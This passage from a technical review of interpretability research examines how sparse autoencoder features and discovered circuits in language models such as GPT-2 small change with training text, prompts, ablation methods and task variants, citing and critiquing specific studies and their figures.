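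For example, suppose an SAE has one feature for dogs and one for labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador feature is active only when the dog feature is. If both have an activation of 1 on a labrador and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same model activations with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by building the dog direction into the labrador feature and switching the dog feature off for labradors, even though the original pair looks sensible to a person.

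For two features i and j whose directions are at an angle θ, the condition requires

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activation of j while i is off) / (average activation of j).

If i is "dog" and j is "labrador", the right side is 0, so the pair fails unless the two directions are identical.

The condition is easy to meet. For example, a feature that has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and is otherwise off has an average activation of 0.05. If it is at right angles to another feature, the pair meets the condition as long as the first feature reaches 0.05 on a single token where the other is off. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence, although a violation is informative. Dorrell stresses that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a set of features to be optimal.

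He tested a 24,576-feature SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText. On about 65,000 tokens of that corpus, about 3,700 features were active often enough to test, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition, even when he included rarer features, which raised the number of pairs to 77 million. He also found no violations on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

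In the violating pairs, one feature responds on English web text to foreign words such as "résumé", and the other responds to grammatical words such as "as" or "like". The grammatical features are nearly always active without the foreign-word feature on that text. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word feature is active so widely that a grammatical feature never appears without it, as if grammatical words were a kind of foreign word. The foreign-word feature has arguably kept its meaning, since the words are French, but a feature that is active almost everywhere is a poor way to describe French text.

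One feature responds to islands and beaches in web text, but in Python code it is active within nested indentation. Its label could score well on new web pages and still be useless for code.

Dorrell also checked larger groups of up to 100 features, though not exhaustively. Some groups failed on code, with violations for 2 of the 25 features he examined, and on Python files, with violations for 3 of 25. No group failed on French or German, but groups came much closer to the limit there than on English text. A related test of what the SAE leaves out of its reconstruction found violations only on code.

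He then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers of GPT-2 small while the network read the same text:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

Violations generally increase with distance from layer 8, but not smoothly. At layer 7, the unexplained variance is twice as high as at layer 8, yet no pair fails. At layer 10, the reconstruction is worse than a constant guess, but only three pairs fail. The test can miss a bad mismatch, so researchers should use it alongside reconstruction error.

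### SAEs trained on different text

Peng and colleagues theorize that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, and that an SAE recovers the ones that are most common in its training text. If so, two SAEs trained on different corpora should still share the features that are common in both.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of features matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually gave no matches, and never more than 15%. As the theory predicts, features that were common in both collections were more likely to match.

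The result supports a shared core of features, but the size of that core is uncertain. One of the five collections contained the text of the other four, which probably raised the overlap for some pairs. But differences in text do not explain every mismatch. O'Neill and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features.

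### Replacements that memorise

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers use it as a simpler replacement for the layer, so it should not only match the layer's output but also compute it in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can match the outputs while computing them differently.

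The layer in his example computes the absolute value of each input number separately, which takes two simple units per number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature for this one input:

output = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

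where p is the repeated input. The original layer gives p no special treatment. As with the memorised examples in superposition, the repeated input gets a feature to itself, but here only the replacement has memorised it.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising the repeated input p because that takes one active feature, while the correct method takes three. Olah found that memorisation depends on how often p repeats multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

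With λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature on its own computes ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 for p, which gives the correct output of 1 in all three positions. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives ReLU(2.9 − 2) = 0.9 in all three positions. A fresh sample from the same source would hardly reveal this error, because it would again contain many exact copies of p and few inputs close to it.

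Olah proposes adding a training penalty so that the transcoder matches how the layer's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty without solving the problem, and that a perfect match may be undesirable in networks with superposition.

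### Would retraining solve the problem?

O'Neill and colleagues recommend that researchers studying medical text train SAEs on medical text. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of comparable size. The advantage is plausible, since an SAE trained this way no longer needs features for unrelated subjects. However, training used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, so very little of it could be held out.

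Specialising an SAE can also make it worse on other data. When Koriagin and colleagues retrained all the features of their Qwen SAE on United Nations debates, its explained variance on the debates rose to 0.850, but on general web text it fell from 0.719 to 0.515. Keeping the old features and adding 1,024 new ones raised explained variance on the debates less, to 0.774, but did not reduce it on general text.

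Retraining does not always help on the target text either. Lim and colleagues tested SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false answers, comparing unchanged versions with versions trained from scratch on the new text. They ran each language model on the reconstructed activations and measured the change in its prediction error. In 6 of the 12 comparisons, the retrained version changed the error more than the unchanged one. The worst case was a GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts, with a change of 0.276 after retraining and 0.047 without it.

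Results were more favourable when Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important features and measured how far the model's output score fell. The fall was larger after retraining in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests that the new features captured more of what the model was using.

Their own method avoids retraining. It rotates the feature directions towards those that matter on the new text and then refits them, using only about 2,000 activations. It reduced the change in prediction error in all 12 comparisons. The refitting is essential: for the GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts, rotation alone removed the misalignment completely, but the normalised fall in output score when 32 features were removed shrank from 0.74 to 0.44.

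The method leaves each feature's activations unchanged, so a label that describes when a feature is active stays as accurate as before, but a label that describes the feature's effect may not. On one prompt where the model predicts "American", the three most important features together promoted other words over nationalities before the adjustment, and nationalities over other words after it.

Retraining from scratch makes this problem worse, because all the new features need new labels. If a researcher has studied a feature in English, training a separate SAE on French won't show whether the feature has the same function in French unless she can match it across the two SAEs. Retraining also requires knowing the target text in advance, which is difficult for an SAE meant to monitor a model in general use.

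## How much does a circuit depend on the prompts used to find it?

A sparse autoencoder trained on different text learns partly different features. Similarly, a circuit discovery method can keep different connections when given new prompts, even if they come from the same generator. Researchers can repeat the discovery on new prompts and compare the circuits, or they can keep one circuit and test its behaviour on new prompts. A circuit can do well on one check and badly on the other.

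### How discovery methods choose connections

Automated methods start from the whole network, represented as a graph in which every component can send its output to any later one. They pair each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer.

ACDC tests the connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from the altered prompt and measures how much the network's output changes on average across the prompts. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Each test therefore depends on what ACDC has already removed, so a slightly different set of prompts can change one early decision and affect many later ones.

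EAP-IG estimates all the effects together. On one prompt, a connection's score is

(change in its activation from the altered to the original prompt) × (average gradient).

The gradient measures how much the gap between the right and wrong answers would grow per unit of activation. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several evenly spaced steps between the altered and original prompts. It then averages each connection's scores over all prompts and keeps the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. A connection that scores +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half averages 0, so EAP-IG drops it even though it matters on every prompt.

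### Finding the circuit again

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, changing the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, each of which repeated some prompts and left out about 37% of them. They also generated new datasets for the same task and paraphrased the prompts. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb.

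They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 72/128 ≈ 0.56. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

The published averages are not quite comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject-verb task, where the Llama circuits have their highest errors. The table therefore also gives averages over the five combinations of model and task that have figures for all three changes.

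| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, all | Jaccard index, five shared | Circuit error, all | Circuit error, five shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the published averages, error halves between new datasets and paraphrases. On the five shared combinations it barely changes.

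The bootstrap samples give the least stable circuits, which is odd because they contain no new prompts. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which a bootstrap is meant to imitate, but that may not be the whole explanation. On IOI, the circuits for the base Llama model had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. Bootstrapping leaves out about a third of the prompts, which seems unlikely to cause so large a difference. The datasets may have differed in some other way, such as size.

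Stability also varies a lot between models and tasks. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every bootstrap sample produced the same circuit. For IOI, the index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in the base Llama model. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8. Of the eight model-task combinations in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that threshold.

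This happens partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects in GPT-2 small exactly, by ablating each connection on each prompt, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the faster estimates from EAP, the predecessor of EAP-IG, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean (1/√100), which is enough to reorder connections near the cut-off.

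More prompts reduce this error, but halving it takes four times as many. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) used samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images to find 20 circuits per class in a vision transformer, a network that processes images with attention heads. As expected, the circuits' average overlap rose with each increase in sample size.

Better scoring can also help. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out that EAP-IG weights the gradient at every step equally, even if the activation hardly moves there. Suppose the gradient is 10 over the first half of the path, where the activation stays still, and 1 over the second half, where the activation rises by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gets 2 × 5.5 = 11, although moving the activation added only about 2 to the answer gap. Their method, CEAP, multiplies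 each gradient by the change in activation at that step and gets 10 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. When they compared circuits found with four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, the CEAP circuits overlapped at least about as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were similarly faithful.

Circuits made of larger units usually vary less from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), a median of 88.6% of the units in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. When the units were single neurons, the median was 3.9%.

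However, the stable circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani ablated the components that recurred across a task's prompts and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. On average, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating a different task's circuit did. A circuit can recur on every prompt because it contains components that are necessary for every task.

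### Different circuits, same computation?

Low overlap matters less if the circuits are interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four groups by how often each token occurs in the model's training data, and added a mixed control group. Running ACDC three times per group on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

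The circuits ACDC found differed between groups of tokens, and even between repeated runs on the same group. But connections that it found with only one group also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC finds one of many circuits that do the same job, and they suggest running it repeatedly and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

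A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, with a cue indicating which to use. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and the same analysis detected the difference in all six. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

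Low overlap between two circuits is not enough to show that the model uses two mechanisms. Researchers also have to run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

### Defensible choices by the researcher

Prompts are one of several things that can vary between two discovery runs. Mahale (2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. He combined six discovery objectives, seven ablation methods, four evaluation metrics and several other settings, all taken from published code, into 15,840 specifications. In 52.3% of them, no circuit met the specification's own threshold, which left 7,561 specifications with a circuit that did.

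A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about how large the circuit is and which part of the network contains most of it. Two randomly chosen specifications led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is large and mostly in the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it is small and mostly in the late layers.

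Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections has a Jaccard index of only 0.001 with a circuit of 10,000 that contains it. The study's median index of 0.04 therefore makes the circuits seem to conflict more than they do. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. But at equal sizes, the circuits produced more consistent statements than random sets of connections.

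The evaluation metric was the most influential choice. Holding it fixed lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. Prompts may still matter more than this suggests, because all the other choices vary in that comparison and make most pairs disagree whatever the prompts are. To isolate the effect of the prompts, a study has to hold everything else fixed, as Méloux and colleagues did.

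Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits answered correctly, and found agreement barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. He takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable. The comparison is only fair if both circuits answered the same prompts, and in his design the random seed changes which prompts are sampled. Even if the result holds, it is compatible with Makou and colleagues' result, because they varied the tokens and repeated the runs with one discovery method, whereas Mahale also varied the objective, the ablation and the circuit size.

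### The choice of ablation

The same circuit can score differently depending on choices such as the ablation method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit, reports on twelve EAP-IG circuits for two tasks in six model families. All twelve scored at least 0.91 on a test that swaps activations between two prompts. When the researchers instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for IOI in Phi-2.

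Replacing ablated signals with their averages can also disrupt a circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing ablated signals with those from an altered prompt. Some of these circuits complete the description of a Python function by naming its next parameter. When average activations were used instead, the accuracy of these circuits fell to 0 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, while a circuit for the same task in Llama 3.2 1B still reached 0.92.

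Researchers also differ in what they ablate. Some keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the discovery method selected any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some findings do hold across types of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates heads in combination to find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. In GPT-2 small on IOI, this method separated backup heads from other heads with an AUROC between 0.941 and 0.974, whether the replacement was zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or random noise. Ablating heads one at a time gave AUROCs between 0.603 and 0.753.

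A held-out test should use the same ablation on the discovery prompts and the new ones. Otherwise, the transfer gap reflects the change in ablation as well as the change in prompts.

### What an average hides

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso applied their worst-case test to three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, for a million pairs in total. The table shows the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

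| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python function descriptions | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model assigns a probability of 1 to "Mary" as the next word, the KL divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the circuit assigns to "Mary". A divergence of 5.15 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 to less than one in two million.

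The IOI circuit performs poorly even on average, but the test was harsher than usual. The original studies paired each prompt with a closely matched altered one, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the altered prompt involve a different object and place, so the circuit had to work with replacement signals about, for example, a different gift in a different shop.

The worst cases followed patterns. For IOI, many involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their generator used only eight objects, so other objects might cause similar problems. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases had the same altered prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt did not contain it.

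Even in its ten worst cases, the Greater-Than circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's. The circuit diverged most from the model when the starting year ended in a high number such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the year in the altered prompt ended in 01, which allows almost any.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's sample-size rule requires 1,049 independent samples to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence at a margin of 0.005. The upper bound is the sample's 99.5th percentile, which here is the sixth-largest value. On average, about 10.5 samples (1%) should lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens less than 5% of the time.

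Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not a million independent samples. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which understates the information in them and gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. The bound also applies only to prompts from the generator.

Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor faithfulness scores on single prompts are often harmless, because many of them come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the effect is 0.02 in the model and 0.12 in the circuit, faithfulness is 6, although the two effects differ by only 0.1. This is a good reason to check the raw numbers behind an extreme score. Small denominators do not explain the IOI failures, though, because those were measured with KL divergence, which has no such denominator.

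### When the more faithful circuit does worse

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so the prompts used to measure it serve as selection data. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well such choices hold up on new prompts. They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, with 100 discovery prompts per run, and kept all circuits for a task the same size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, and used another 100 prompts to test how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead.

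A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with higher validation faithfulness does worse on the test prompts. The results below cover four language-model tasks and use values from other prompts as the replacement. Edge-SP, the last method, uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss on test prompts when misranked |
|---|---|---|
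| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so faithfulness is useful but far from reliable. However, the losses are small, and each of the 100 prompts counts for one point, so some of the reversals may come from noise in the test scores. The two measures also differ in that KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, while agreement depends only on the top answer.

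Noise cannot explain the results with other ablations. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly swapped connections in and out of published circuits and compared pairs of the resulting circuits. For Greater-Than, 4.4% of pairs were misranked when the replacement values came from other prompts, with an average loss of 1.2 points. When the validation score used zeros instead, 53.4% were misranked, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

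Geng and colleagues think ablation itself causes many of these errors. The remaining components receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, and a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate them. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, restoring between 5% and 80% of the eligible groups of connections. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both the validation and test prompts.

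They corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, 60 of them with a selection at the 5% level. This supports their explanation, but 96% is not an estimate for misranked pairs in general, because they chose pairs with a loss of at least half a point whose misranking appeared on both sets of prompts, and each pair had many chances to succeed. The experiment also doesn't show how often restoring signals would overturn a correct ranking.

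### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to the discovery data will not affect the result. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each discovery example at random with probability p_del, and find a circuit from the examples that remain. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. For each component or connection, count the share of these circuits that include it.
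3. Include it if the share is above a threshold τ, such as 0.9, and exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ. In between, abstain, which in practice leaves it out of the circuit.

A statistical correction allows for the limited number of repetitions, so that the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers up to r edits to the discovery data, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

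r = floor(log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del).

The formula holds because edits to r examples make no difference to a run that deletes all of them, which happens with probability p_del^r. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5, which means p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, the right side is 0.6. Since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, the radius is 4.

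The argument proves that the majority stays on the same side, but not that the share stays above τ. In this example, four edits could reduce a share of 0.91 to about 0.57, and the procedure would then abstain. The proof therefore doesn't establish Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified circuit itself remains unchanged within the radius.

A larger radius requires deleting more data. The Greater-Than experiment in GPT-2 small reached a radius of 50 by deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which left an average of one prompt per run. Image circuits became much less accurate at radii of 11 and 59 when there were only 50 images per class, but with 1,000 images per class, even circuits with a radius of 59 outperformed ordinary ones.

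Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet photographs in ResNet-101, an image network, and tested them on the same photographs and on shifted images. The main image results use a radius of 1, and the table gives accuracy at whichever circuit size scored best.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
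| Blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The paper's headline figure of 56% higher accuracy is a relative increase, equal to 34 percentage points, on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers. The certified circuits were also smaller in every case. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs gave lower accuracy, so the high threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

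These accuracies do not measure faithfulness. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce what the network does. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Comparing each circuit's answers with the full network's, including its mistakes, would avoid this problem. Geng and colleagues did this on most of their tasks.

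The first row reuses the photographs from discovery, so it is not a held-out test. The shifted images are new, but the best circuit size was chosen separately on each test set, so they also served as selection data. The gains also depend on the network. In a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit answered every fresh prompt correctly on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. The certified circuits' advantage there was having 38% to 75% fewer connections.

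The guarantee also does not cover a fresh sample of prompts. Replacing all 100 discovery prompts counts as 100 edits, and the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report is 59. Repeating the discovery on entirely new prompts would test whether a certified circuit reappears.

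## Does a circuit explain the same task in another form?

A discovery method may keep returning the same circuit only because all the prompts have the same form. To find out whether the circuit explains the task itself, researchers have to run it on prompts with a different form. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a good starting point because its discoverers described the algorithm they think it carries out, so we can predict which prompts the algorithm should fail on.

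### An algorithm and the prompts that should defeat it

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps. It finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that appears more than once, and outputs the name that remains. Different attention heads carry out each step:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads send the same signal by a longer route, with help from previous-token heads.
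2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They read this signal and make the name-mover heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads also act at the final "to". They copy the name they attend to most, which is now "Mary".

The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at the token position where that head performs its function, so it covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

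The algorithm works only if exactly one name is not repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) broke this condition by inserting "Mary was happy." between the two clauses. Both names then appear twice, so removing repeated names leaves nothing to output. In a second variant, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench." Mary now appears three times and John twice, so an algorithm that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John". To a human reader, the answer is still clearly "Mary".

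They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average score gap between "Mary" and "John".

| Prompts | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" repeated once | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" repeated twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness is the circuit's gap divided by the model's, with no empty baseline. A gap of 3.484 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John" (e^3.484). With two repeats of "Mary", the model's ratio falls to about 3.4, while the circuit's is about 24. The extra mentions make the task harder for GPT-2 but barely affect the circuit's performance.

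### How ablation gives the answer away

The circuit does better than the model because of the way researchers isolate it. When "Mary" appears twice, the process goes as follows:

1. In the full model, duplicate-token heads respond at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. Both signals reach the S-inhibition heads, so the model partly suppresses the right answer along with the wrong one.
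3. To test the circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with averages. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so their signal about "Mary" disappears.
4. The S-inhibition heads now receive a signal only about "John". They suppress "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. They confirmed it by comparing where heads attend in the full model and in the isolated circuit. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit. A duplicate-token head and two induction heads shift in the same direction. Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 can still do the task.

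The circuit's positions depend on researchers labeling which token is the second mention of the subject, and in these prompts that name is always the wrong answer. The circuit's high score therefore comes from the choice of positions and doesn't show how GPT-2 chooses between two repeated names.

A different circuit design avoids the problem. Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on almost the same kind of prompt, with a middle sentence about Mary talking on the phone. Their automatically discovered circuit scored 0.73 on ordinary prompts and 0.61 on these. Their circuits keep or drop a connection at every token position at once, and their replacement values come from a prompt in which "Mary" still appears twice. Both differences in method preserve the signal about "Mary", which probably explains why the circuit didn't outperform the model.

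### Do reused heads count as generalisation?

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each variant. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original and all 110 of its connections. The circuit for one repeat needs 10 more connections, which carry information from the second "Mary", and the circuit for two repeats needs 20. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

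That conclusion is reasonable if it means that GPT-2 uses the same heads for all three kinds of prompt. The search could have found other important heads and did not. But a circuit is also supposed to behave like the model, and the original one does not. A researcher who had only the circuit would predict that repeating "Mary" makes little difference, but it cuts the model's score gap by 39% and then by 65%.

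The added connections help most when "Mary" appears three times, where faithfulness changes from 2.586 to about 0.79. When the name appears twice, faithfulness changes from 1.285 to about 0.77, which is only slightly closer to 1. In that case, the larger circuit underestimates the model's gap by almost as much as the original circuit overestimated it.

On the new prompts, the order of the names also affects GPT-2's performance, although it makes no difference in the three-step algorithm. When both names appear twice, the model does better if "Mary" comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues traced this to a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

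The order of the names also matters for ordinary IOI prompts. Rai and colleagues found one GPT-2 circuit on prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and another on prompts that begin "When John and Mary". On the "John and Mary" prompts, the first circuit scored 0.52 and the second 0.85. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the circuit found on the opposite order lowered the score by at most 0.04 for either order.

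### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Swapping the names is one of many changes Rai and colleagues made to build 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, arithmetic and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the cup is in box A, the pen is in box B" and has to output what a given box contains. In sequence completion, it has to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Each variant has 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts.

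The study used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. Each circuit consists of the 5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. The study compared only variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names. A circuit fails to transfer if it does worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise.

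| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each of the 136 pairs counts as two transfers, one in each direction, and 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs, and many of those pairs have a circuit in common with other pairs. For example, eight circuits, one for each position in a list of eight boxes, form 28 pairs in each of two models.

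The most striking failure was in Qwen, where the position circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.80 on its own test prompts, at least 0.68 on questions about boxes two to seven, and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. Rai and colleagues describe this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results 0.93 is the eighth-box circuit's score on those questions. The transfer gap is therefore 0.53, from 0.80 to 0.27, and the first-box circuit scored 0.66 lower than the eighth-box circuit on questions about the eighth box.

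Replacing names with letters in IOI caused a failure in both directions in all three models. The altered prompts end with "Person X gave a drink to Person", and the model has to answer "Y". The rule is the same, but both the names and the last word of the prompt have changed, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the failure.

### Which transfers should count as successes?

The rule for counting failures is strict in one respect, because the noise estimate covers only the test prompts. Rai and colleagues kept the circuit fixed, repeatedly drew random samples of the test prompts, and measured how much the circuit's score varied. A circuit found on a fresh set of discovery prompts would also differ somewhat, and their estimate leaves this out. The omission could matter for three of the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction, because in one direction their shortfall exceeds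 the noise by two percentage points or less.

The rule is lenient because only a low score counts as a failure. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a success even though the eight-box circuit produced almost twice the model's effect. The rule would also count the original IOI circuit as transferring to prompts with "Mary" repeated twice, because 2.586 is higher than 0.79. The two-box and eight-box lists count as a case of one-way transfer, but there would be no transfer in either direction if overshooting also counted as a failure.

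A fairer rule would compare how far each score is from 1. It would also make the published scores easier to interpret as evidence about mechanisms, since a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference doesn't reproduce it.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

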